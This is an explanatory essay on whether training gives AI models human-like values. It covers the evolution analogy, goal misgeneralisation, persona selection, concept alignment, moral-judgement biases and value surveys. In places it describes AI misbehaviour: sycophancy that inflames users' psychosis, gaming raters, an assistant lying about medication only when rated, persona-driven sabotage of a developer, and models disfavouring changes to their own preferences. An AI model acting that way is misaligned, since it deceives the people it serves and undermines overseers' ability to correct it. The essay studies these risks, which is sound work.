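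Understanding honesty and being motivated by it therefore require different tests. An exam can show whether a system understands honesty, but even the titanium-cube maker in the If Anyone Builds It supplement could "ace a written exam on ethics". Testing whether honesty motivates the system requires observing what it does when a lie would get it a better score.

Another page of the supplement, *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), claims that chatbots already show the difference. It describes models that agreed that inflaming a person's psychosis is bad, and then routinely inflamed it. This behaviour is worrying, but it could have more than one cause. A model might recognise the harm and keep flattering the user anyway, or it might fail to apply the general principle in a long conversation about a discovery the user believes they have made. More understanding might fix the second fault but not the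 first.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best-known argument that training will not produce the motives developers want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's supplement, explains the argument using squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed, so squirrels today have an urge to hide nuts, and they don't need to know about winter or genes to have it. A squirrel that planned its whole life around having descendants might do even better, but it would need a far more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive before they could evolve one.

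Human tastes developed in a similar way. Sweet food was usually nutritious, and well-fed people had more surviving children. Genes could link pleasure to the taste of sugar more easily than to the concept of nutrition, which no brain at the time contained. People later invented food that was sweeter than anything in nature and much worse for them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

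Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, strengthens whatever currently improves the score, regardless of what the developers had in mind.
- Simple drives that happen to go along with the intended goal, such as an urge to flatter users, are often the easiest improvements to find.
- Some of these drives remain as the system becomes more capable.
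- A more capable system has new options, and those that best satisfy its drives are no longer the ones people wanted.

The supplement adds that even a system without such crude drives would have learned from ambiguous data. A policy of helping people earns the same reward as a policy of getting them to say it helped, as long as the raters judge correctly. Whenever the raters make a mistake, the second policy earns more. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would pursue something that seems weird and pointless to people, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

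The online *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the claim that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it "barely justified". The analogy with evolution does show that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Beavers, for example, plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. It is less certain how far this predicts the results of training a language model.

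Humans' taste for sugar evolved before any brain had a concept of nutrition, whereas a language model learns the concepts of health and honesty in pretraining, before developers start rewarding it for good answers. This later training can therefore attach motivation to a concept the model already has, which evolution could not do for early humans. But the model has also learned the concept of what raters will approve of, and training might attach motivation to that.

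Unlike evolution, developers can also notice mistakes and correct them. If they find that a model flatters people, they can change its training, which makes their work more like dog breeding. Breeders have produced many reliably friendly dogs without understanding a dog's brain. But breeders are much cleverer than dogs, and a dog that bites is easy to identify. Developers can correct only the faults they detect. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet".

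The size of the mismatch also matters. Ice cream is still food, and it is full of the sugar and fat that human tastes evolved to detect. The supplement also acknowledges in a note that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. The analogy therefore supports the prediction that a trained system's goals will differ from the intended ones, but it does not establish that they will be alien. Even a small difference could become important in a system with great power over its surroundings. Carlsmith argues that a system with strange drives could still be safe, but that is a separate question.

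### Keys, chests and moral understanding

Artificial agents have produced small versions of the sugar problem. Thorstad recounts a 2022 experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys, but also came to pursue keys for their own sake. When the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in the case of the moved coin, but here a means had become an end. Thorstad also describes an agent that was trained where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop them down as fast as possible, then caused deforestation elsewhere.

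Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about language models from such results. The agent with the keys was a simple system trained on a game, while a language model has learned from text about almost everything people know. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed. It answered no, because the game awards points for opening chests. He expects systems to misgeneralise less as they become more capable and train in more varied situations.

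Thorstad makes a similar reply to a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with this sole aim. It proposed sensible research strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone, it refused on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. The exchange illustrates an argument he takes from Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) that moral understanding helps protect against badly worded goals.

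This is a good reply to the worry that a machine will take its instructions too literally, because programmers no longer have to reduce "cure cancer" to a formula and hope they have included every exception. It is a weaker reply to the worry about drives acquired in training. GPT-4o's answers show that the model can produce what a decent agent would say, but a deceptive agent could do the same. The answers are still some evidence about behaviour, because a language model acts by producing text, including commands to other software, and it may use some of the same processing to answer questions and to act. But this evidence is limited, because giving Thorstad a different answer would not have advanced any goal the model might have.

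Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and that language models had largely overcome this difficulty. A developer can now ask a model whether a plan is acceptable and get an answer roughly as good as an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

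Both could be right, since Barnett's claim is about whether people can specify a good goal and Yudkowsky's is about whether a system will adopt it. Progress on specification also helps with motivation. The company behind the health assistant could replace its crude wristband score with a model that judges whether the family would approve of each action, and reward the assistant based on those judgments. Putting the wristband on the dog would then earn no reward. But the assistant might learn to score well with the model without learning to care about the family, and it would have an incentive to find cases the model gets wrong.

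### Assistants as learned characters

Understanding human values may not be enough to make a model act on them, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that its behavior depends mostly on the personality of a character it simulates. All three work at Anthropic and draw many of their examples from its assistant, Claude. In their opening example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To predict what David will do, a model has to represent his ambitions. Pretraining on a large and varied body of text therefore teaches models to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

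On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If developers reward an answer, the model shifts towards characters who would have given it. This would explain why training a model to insert security flaws into code can also make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious. It would also explain why this does not happen when the user has asked for the flaws, because the character is then just following instructions.

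This is the most promising way to defend the third step of the argument. A writer who creates a kind nurse gives her accurate beliefs about kindness and also has her get up at night when a patient calls. If Marks and colleagues are right, developers can select a character who is already motivated by concern for others, instead of having to create that concern from scratch.

Training can also select a bad persona by accident. Marks and colleagues predict that dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment, rather than from unpredictable alien drives. For example, an Assistant that believes people have forced it to do menial work might sabotage its developer out of revenge. Stories about AI are another source of bad traits. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model continued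 with "making paperclips". Training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the model would have read about machines that have one. So the account predicts human-like motives, but not human values in the sense of what people would want a powerful machine to promote.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that training on human text gives a model a human-like mind. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She does not get drunk by doing this, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They argue that predicting many different people is different from being one person, and that whatever lies behind a model's kind words "isn't very human-like at all". They add that if a model were trained to say only noble things, its words would still be a performance.

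Marks and colleagues could accept much of this, because they distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it. The disagreement is over whether the network has goals of its own, as an actress has her own plans for the evening after the show. If it has none, the character's goals are the only ones there are, and it matters little for behaviour whether the character's kindness is "real". The example of the drunks shows that a good predictor need not share the states it predicts, but Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument about training to show that the predictor will acquire strange goals.

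Marks and colleagues do not claim to know the answer either. In one of their experiments, a user says that a coin toss will decide between a pleasant probability problem (heads) and a request for help with poisoning a city's water (tails). The model then continues the user's message instead of replying to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the version with only pretraining usually gave the two about equal probability. Perhaps the network itself now has preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

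In an intermediate case, a model that a company trains to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. Engagement would then be the system's objective, because its choices would promote it, even though none of the characters would have that goal. Marks and colleagues think that much longer reinforcement learning could create more goals that belong to no character. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

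Some traits that developers want in a model are rare among characters in human writing. Few people are comfortable with someone switching them off or rewriting their personality, and a model that imitates people closely may not be either. Marks and colleagues therefore want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining improved the assistant's behavior and more descriptions of badly behaved AI worsened it.

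## How machine and human thinking differ, and what that does to inferences about values

If training can select a kind character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, people might hope to predict a language model the way they predict each other. Most users already do so without noticing. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The assistant acts as a kind person would.
2. Someone who acts kindly in familiar situations will usually act kindly in new ones.
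3. So the assistant will act kindly in new situations too.

The first premise has some support. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The second premise uses "someone" to mean a person and is a fair generalisation about people, but the conclusion is about a machine.

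### Why kindness carries over in people

Suppose the family hires a nurse to look after the grandmother. After a good week, nobody feels a need to test whether the nurse would help if the grandmother fell in the garden instead of the bathroom. A week is enough because the family already knows a lot about the nurse that they never observed. She has a body, so she knows what a fall feels like. She was born with social drives that make a cry for help hard to ignore, and adults comforted and scolded her throughout her childhood. She also learned to group events much as other people do, so to her a fall in the garden is obviously the same kind of event as a fall in the bathroom.

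An assistant built on a language model has no such body and no evolved drives. Its only upbringing is second-hand, through training text written by people who had one. Its concepts come from the same text and probably overlap a good deal with people's. So how far the second premise applies to the assistant depends on how much of the nurse's reliability comes from things the assistant lacks.

### Anthropomorphism

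Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, motives or feelings to something without adequate grounds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why people do it. One is that mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so evolution favoured people who were quick to see agents. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear.

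Fluent language makes the impression of a human mind much stronger. Until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so conversation was good evidence of such a mind. Freire and colleagues call the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The illusion may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

People can sometimes reasonably say that a machine wants something. By Dung's test for goals, a chess program can want to capture the queen, because saying so helps people predict its moves. But that doesn't justify expecting the program to feel pleased afterwards. Freire and colleagues recommend judging each capacity separately, because evidence that a system can plan is not evidence that it feels concern.

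### Drives, learning and copies

The nurse's social drives support her kindness when it is inconvenient. If she ignored the grandmother's call at three in the morning, she would probably feel guilty and dread facing the family. An assistant may produce the same comforting words without having anything that functions like guilt. Its good conduct when helping is easy is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do when helping conflicts with another objective. The same difference undermines some pessimistic predictions. The family has no particular reason to expect the assistant to tire of the grandmother's stories or resent her for being rude. A model might imitate resentment because its training text contains so much of it, but it has no inherited tendency to resent anyone.

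A different learning history makes it harder to infer one ability from another. A nurse who can explain why a frail patient shouldn't be left alone will almost certainly notice when one is, because she learned the rule and its applications together. A model may have learned the explanation from textbooks and its habits from raters who never saw a patient. What a family learns about its assistant may not even hold after a switch to a successor model, though the name and voice stay the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares what two OpenAI models each advised in 1,000 answers about a runaway trolley that someone can divert by pulling a lever. GPT-4o clearly recommended pulling it 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. In a second dilemma, GPT-4o never recommended pushing a man off a footbridge, and o1-mini recommended it 40.1% of the time.

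A group of copies of one model is harder to predict than a group of people, because the copies can all share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 families each employ a different nurse, and each nurse has a 1% chance of mishandling some rare emergency. If the emergency strikes every household, about ten nurses will get it wrong, and the chance that all 1,000 do is practically zero. Now suppose all the families use copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a fault that makes it mishandle this emergency. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 failures and a 99% chance of none. Real copies see different conversations and won't always act alike, so the actual risk lies between these two cases. Still, a second opinion from another copy is worth much less than one from another nurse, because the copy is more likely to repeat the first one's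 mistake.

Human attitudes to death are also a poor guide to how a machine might value its own survival, because models can be copied. A person has one life to protect. If ten thousand copies of a model are running, it is unclear whether a system that valued its survival would try to protect the conversation, the copy or the model.

### Concept alignment

Two agents can give a value the same importance and still act differently because they disagree about which cases it covers. Researchers call agreement on the cases concept alignment, and people rely on it constantly. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of an eyelid that closes quickly, which could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. The muscle movement is the same in all three, but the intention and social meaning differ.

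Suppose the grandmother falls on her way home from the shop. She is unhurt and would rather nobody knew. That evening her daughter asks the assistant how the day went, and it answers that her mother had a nice walk to the shop. The daughter and the assistant both value honesty, but the assistant takes it to mean not stating falsehoods, so it counts its answer, which was true, as honest. The daughter would consider the answer dishonest, because she thinks honesty includes not leaving people with a false impression about something important to them.

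The daughter and the assistant would still disagree even if they gave honesty the same weight. Suppose both score a dishonest act as −10, sparing the grandmother a fuss as +2, and telling the daughter everything as 0. The daughter counts leaving out the fall as dishonest, so she scores it 2 − 10 = −8 and concludes that the assistant should have mentioned it. The assistant doesn't count it as dishonest, so it scores the omission +2 and keeps quiet. Raising the penalty for dishonesty from 10 to 100 doesn't help, because the assistant still doesn't apply it to this case.

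If the daughter finds out, she may wrongly conclude that the assistant cares very little about honesty, and so mispredict what it will do. She might expect it to tell an outright lie for a benefit of 3, but it would refuse, because it would score that lie at 3 − 10 = −7. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) analyses this error mathematically. It shows that an observer who infers an agent's values from its behaviour, but ignores differences in concepts, can be systematically wrong about those values. The paper proposes inferring the agent's concepts and values together.

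People disagree with each other in this way too. The grandmother's son may think her fall is her own business and that the assistant did the right thing. But two people who grew up in the same society usually know which cases are disputed and can ask about them. With a machine, the disputed cases may be ones nobody would think to ask about.

### Measuring representational alignment

One way to look for such differences is to measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same things as similar and different. A common test shows three items and asks for the odd one out. Given a spoon, a fork and a dog, nearly everyone picks the dog, which implies that the spoon and fork are the most similar pair. After many such choices, researchers can estimate a similarity score s for every pair. In a standard model, the probability that someone keeps items i and j together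 and rejects k is

$$P(ij \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the score is 2 for spoon and fork and 0 for the other two pairs, the formula predicts that people will reject the dog about 79% of the time. Researchers can estimate one set of scores from people's choices and another from a model's, then compare the two.

For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from a language model and from a model that also processes images. The 1,854 everyday objects they used form more than a billion possible triples, so they used this sample of judgements to fit a description of each object along 66 dimensions. The dimensions were mostly easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The descriptions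 also corresponded to patterns of activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

This is substantial evidence that language models do not categorize things in a wholly unfamiliar way. It is less informative about honesty. A model and a person can agree that spoons go with forks and still disagree about whether keeping quiet about a fall belongs with lying about it or with keeping quiet about a birthday present. The daughter would pick the present as the odd one out, while the assistant would pick the lie. The same method could test for such disagreements, but the items would have to be morally relevant situations, including unusual ones.

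### Biases in models' moral decisions

Rewording a moral dilemma also tests whether a model's behaviour carries over from one situation to another, since a new wording is about the smallest change a situation can have. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral judgements of people with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, the models and a representative US sample of 285 people responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

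People tend to judge harm they cause through action more harshly than harm they allow through inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models showed a stronger version of this bias. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it meant leaving things as they were, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average. Someone who had seen only the second kind of question would have thought the models almost always altruistic.

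The models also tended to answer "no" both when asked whether a person would be wrong to do something and when asked whether they would be wrong not to do it, a bias that people mostly lacked. On the Reddit conflicts, the average difference between the two forms of the question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. People's answers to one form were therefore a better guide than the models' answers to how they would answer the other.

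The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the difference comes from how a model was trained, and not simply from its being a machine. The chatbot showed these biases even though the company had presumably tried to make it better behaved. But this part of the evidence comes from a single family of models.

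Later work makes the result look more general but less simple. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 paired dilemmas, objecting that Cheung and colleagues had used only 13. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, the driver's friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both asking and objecting leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so its answers cannot both follow from a view about what should happen to the deer. The rate of these double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models.

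Larger models did better within each of three model families. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% in the small version to 11.0% in the large one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double refusals but chose to intervene in both versions 22.7% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate of double refusals to about 30%, compared with 17% in a random sample from the wider pool. They didn't test people on these dilemmas, so the rates don't measure how much worse the models are than people.

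Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering made double refusals less common on average, while asking it to answer first and then argue against its answer made them more common. The second method might well help a thoughtful person, which illustrates how advice based on human thinking can fail for a machine.

### A stable position behind unstable answers

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found evidence that models often have a moral position even when their answers are inconsistent. When a model wrongly answers "no" to two opposite questions, the cause may be a bias toward the word "no", toward the place where "no" appears in the list of options, or toward rejecting something. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and twenty dilemmas.

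With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall pull of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from its position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased on the usual test without reasoning (−0.08), but it had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever verdict was affirmative, which that test cannot detect. Substantial reasoning reduced the largest of these effects but did not remove every kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

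Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The decisions also correlated well with the models' graded ratings of the same options, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models did have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, and the yes-or-no format had obscured them. Anyone who inferred the models' values from the yes-or-no answers would have mistaken quirks of the format for values. However, these were familiar dilemmas, and a stable opinion about a trolley problem does not establish a motive.

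### The precedent of adversarial images

Image recognition is an earlier and clearer example of machines achieving similar results to people through different processing. In the 2010s, neural networks came close to human accuracy on some tests of recognising objects in photographs, but that accuracy did not show that they recognised a panda by its ears, eyes and black-and-white fur. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a picture that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and added a pattern too faint for people to see. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

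*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) later argued that networks are fooled partly because they use subtle patterns that help identify objects in ordinary photographs. People don't use these patterns, but the networks weren't trained to ignore them. People and networks gave the same answers on ordinary photographs, so no number of those photographs would have revealed the difference.

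A system's grasp of kindness could likewise match people's in every case anyone tried and still fail in others. The comparison is limited, though, because the pattern that made a network label a panda as a gibbon was found by deliberate search and would hardly ever occur by chance. The gap between people and networks was also smaller than it first seemed. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed that images designed to fool networks could also mislead people who saw them only for an instant.

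### Evidence that machines and people think alike

Different systems may be converging on similar ways of representing the world, an idea Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that more capable language models represent the similarities between things more as image models do, despite learning from text rather than pictures. They suggest that text and pictures both come from the same world, so systems that model it well will end up modelling it similarly. If so, human brains might be converging on the same representations. But on their main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, agreement between language and image models reached only about 0.16, and they leave open whether this is strong or weak.

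Convergence is also more plausible for distinctions that exist whether or not anyone cares about them, such as the one between a spoon and a dog. The difference between tact and deceit depends much more on what people care about, so a system could model the physical world perfectly and still distinguish them differently than people do. Language models have an advantage here because people often write about tact and deceit.

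Machine and human thought may be similar in organisation as well as content. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which a small amount of information at a time becomes available to many specialised processes, so that a person who notices smoke can mention it, remember it and plan an escape. If language models work in a similar way, it is more reasonable to expect that what a model can report also influences what it does. That would make its statements better evidence about its reasons. It wouldn't show that the reasons are good, since people with good values and people with bad ones have brains with the same general layout.

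### The opposite error

Different processing makes different values possible, but people have to investigate whether a machine's values do differ from human ones, and where. A calculator and a shopkeeper, for example, add up a bill by entirely different methods and get the same total. People who have learned to distrust anthropomorphism sometimes argue that a machine's values must be alien because it works differently from a person, but this is no better than the everyday inference.

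Assuming that a machine is alien can also lead people to ignore good evidence. Suppose the assistant repeatedly tells the daughter that her mother has taken her pills when she hasn't, and does so only on days when someone will rate its performance. A family member who insists that software cannot "really" deceive anyone might attribute this to random error. The pattern is much easier to predict if we assume that the assistant is trying to get a good rating, which doesn't require it to have feelings. Freire and colleagues likewise say that their term for the illusion does not imply that every psychological description of an AI system is wrong.

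Current models sort everyday objects much as people do and give fairly stable answers to well-known dilemmas, yet the word "no" can change their answers in a way that would be odd in a person. This evidence is too mixed to support either Yudkowsky and Soares's view that such models are hardly human-like or the assumption that a model which talks like a nurse will act like one.

### What a difference in thinking shows

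A difference in thinking mainly makes a system harder to predict, which can matter even if there is no reason to think its values are worse. Suppose the family scores how well someone would handle an unfamiliar emergency, where 7 is good and anything below 3 is a disaster. They guess 7 for both the nurse and the assistant, but they have known many people and few machines, so they are less sure about the assistant. If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1 point for the nurse and 3 for the assistant, the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 30,000 with the nurse and about 1 in 11 with the assistant. The assistant is also much more likely than the nurse to do far better than expected.

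The numbers are invented, but they show why "it might be just as good as a person" is poor reassurance when a failure would be very harmful. They also show why unpredictability is not evidence of bad values, since the best guess was the same for both. One response is to build machines with more human-like drives, so that experience with people becomes a better guide. Another is to look for safety that doesn't depend on human-like motives. A more immediate response is to observe the assistant in many more situations than anyone would demand of a nurse, especially ones in which its concepts might differ from the family's.

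## The gap measured in current AI models

Researchers have studied the values of current language models by asking the models what they prefer, reading past conversations to see which values their answers convey, and watching what they do when they have a chance to misbehave. These methods measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on another, so nobody can combine the results into one figure for the gap between machine and human values.

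### Forcing models to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models value by asking them. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, labelled "A" and "B", and each model had to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They also asked every question with the options swapped, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Since 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

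If a model's choices are coherent enough, a utility function can summarise them. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights for AIs have 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

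Such a function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, appeared in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues could also partly read the utilities off the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These results are good evidence that the answers are not just noise.

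Coherent preferences need not be human ones. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, would have no circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some disturbing preferences in current models. GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which suggests that they were less disposed to accept correction (less corrigible), though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist changes. Other results were more reassuring, such as the tendency of more capable models to dislike outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion.

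The figure of ten American lives needs careful reading. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of a single life, and a measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life when b is higher for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If a is 1 and every outcome has a spread of 1, a model with this exchange rate would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 95% of the time. If a is 0.1, it would do so about 56% of the time. So an exchange rate of ten to one could reflect a strong preference for one nationality, or a slight preference in a model that responds weakly to the number of lives.

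### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of nationalities but let GPT-4o answer "No preference". It gave this answer for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Khan and colleagues used a simpler scoring method, so they did not recalculate the exchange rates.

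Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such preferences in response to how a question is asked. That is plausible, but developers may instead have trained GPT-4o to give neutral answers about nationality, in which case forcing it to choose could expose a bias that the neutral answers hide. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny the preference if asked directly. The two explanations would lead to different predictions about a system that has to send its only ambulance to one of two patients, where it can't answer "no preference". Neither experiment put the model in that position.

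Other changes that should not matter also affected the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country.

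Similar problems appeared in a simulated hiring task, where the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as how individualist or collectivist they sounded. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Recruiters may well use models in this way, and few would expect a request for reasons to change which applicants the model favours.

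People's answers also depend on a question's wording. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites research in which models' sensitivity to wording resembled human response biases. Unstable answers therefore don't prove that a model has no values, any more than they do for a person. Huang's finding that models often hold steady positions behind inconsistent yes-or-no answers supports this. Still, unstable answers mean that we can learn little from a result in a single format. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not make such tests fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance and have others try to break the results.

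Forced choices remain a popular way to measure models' values. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of pairwise comparisons to rank people, companies, countries and Pokémon by how much models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 favour them. A model forced to choose between Pokémon will produce a favourite whether or not it cares about them, and the same could be true of countries. A ranking alone also doesn't show how much a model would give up for the things at the top.

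### Comparing models with survey respondents

Many researchers who compare models with people take the human answers from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 of its questions and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. They asked each question in several ways. The simplest prompt was in English and did not mention a country. In others, which used the language of the interviews, they told the model the user's country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

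The table gives the average gap between a model's answers and those of people in the relevant country. The gap would be 0 if everyone there gave the model's answer, and 1 if everyone's answer were as far from the model's as possible.

| Model | No country mentioned | User's country stated | Answering as a person from there | Predicting a person from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
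| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

A gap of 0.3 may not be as large as it sounds, because no single answer can match a divided population. Suppose 62% of people in a country answer yes to a question and 38% answer no. A model that says yes has a gap of 0.38, the share of people who disagree with it. A person picked at random from the same country has a larger gap on average, 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.47. The gaps in the table are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for judging how different a model's values are from people's.

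In all 13 countries, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were better at predicting people's answers than at answering as those people. This gap is a small, measurable version of the difference between understanding a value and being motivated by it. GPT-5.4's own answers evidently match Jordanians' views less closely than its predictions do, even when the user is identified as Jordanian. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Some Jordanians would like an assistant that shares their country's majority view, and others would find it presumptuous. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

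Mentioning a country helped most with religion, gender roles and work, where differences between countries are well known, and much less with trust in institutions and democracy. A model may be relying partly on national stereotypes, which will sometimes give the right average for the wrong reasons.

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 questions on which countries disagree most and compared its answers with average answers from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Libya (0.28) and Pakistan (0.29). The United States ranked only 14th, at 0.77. On most of the questions, Claude's position was more extreme than the average in any country.

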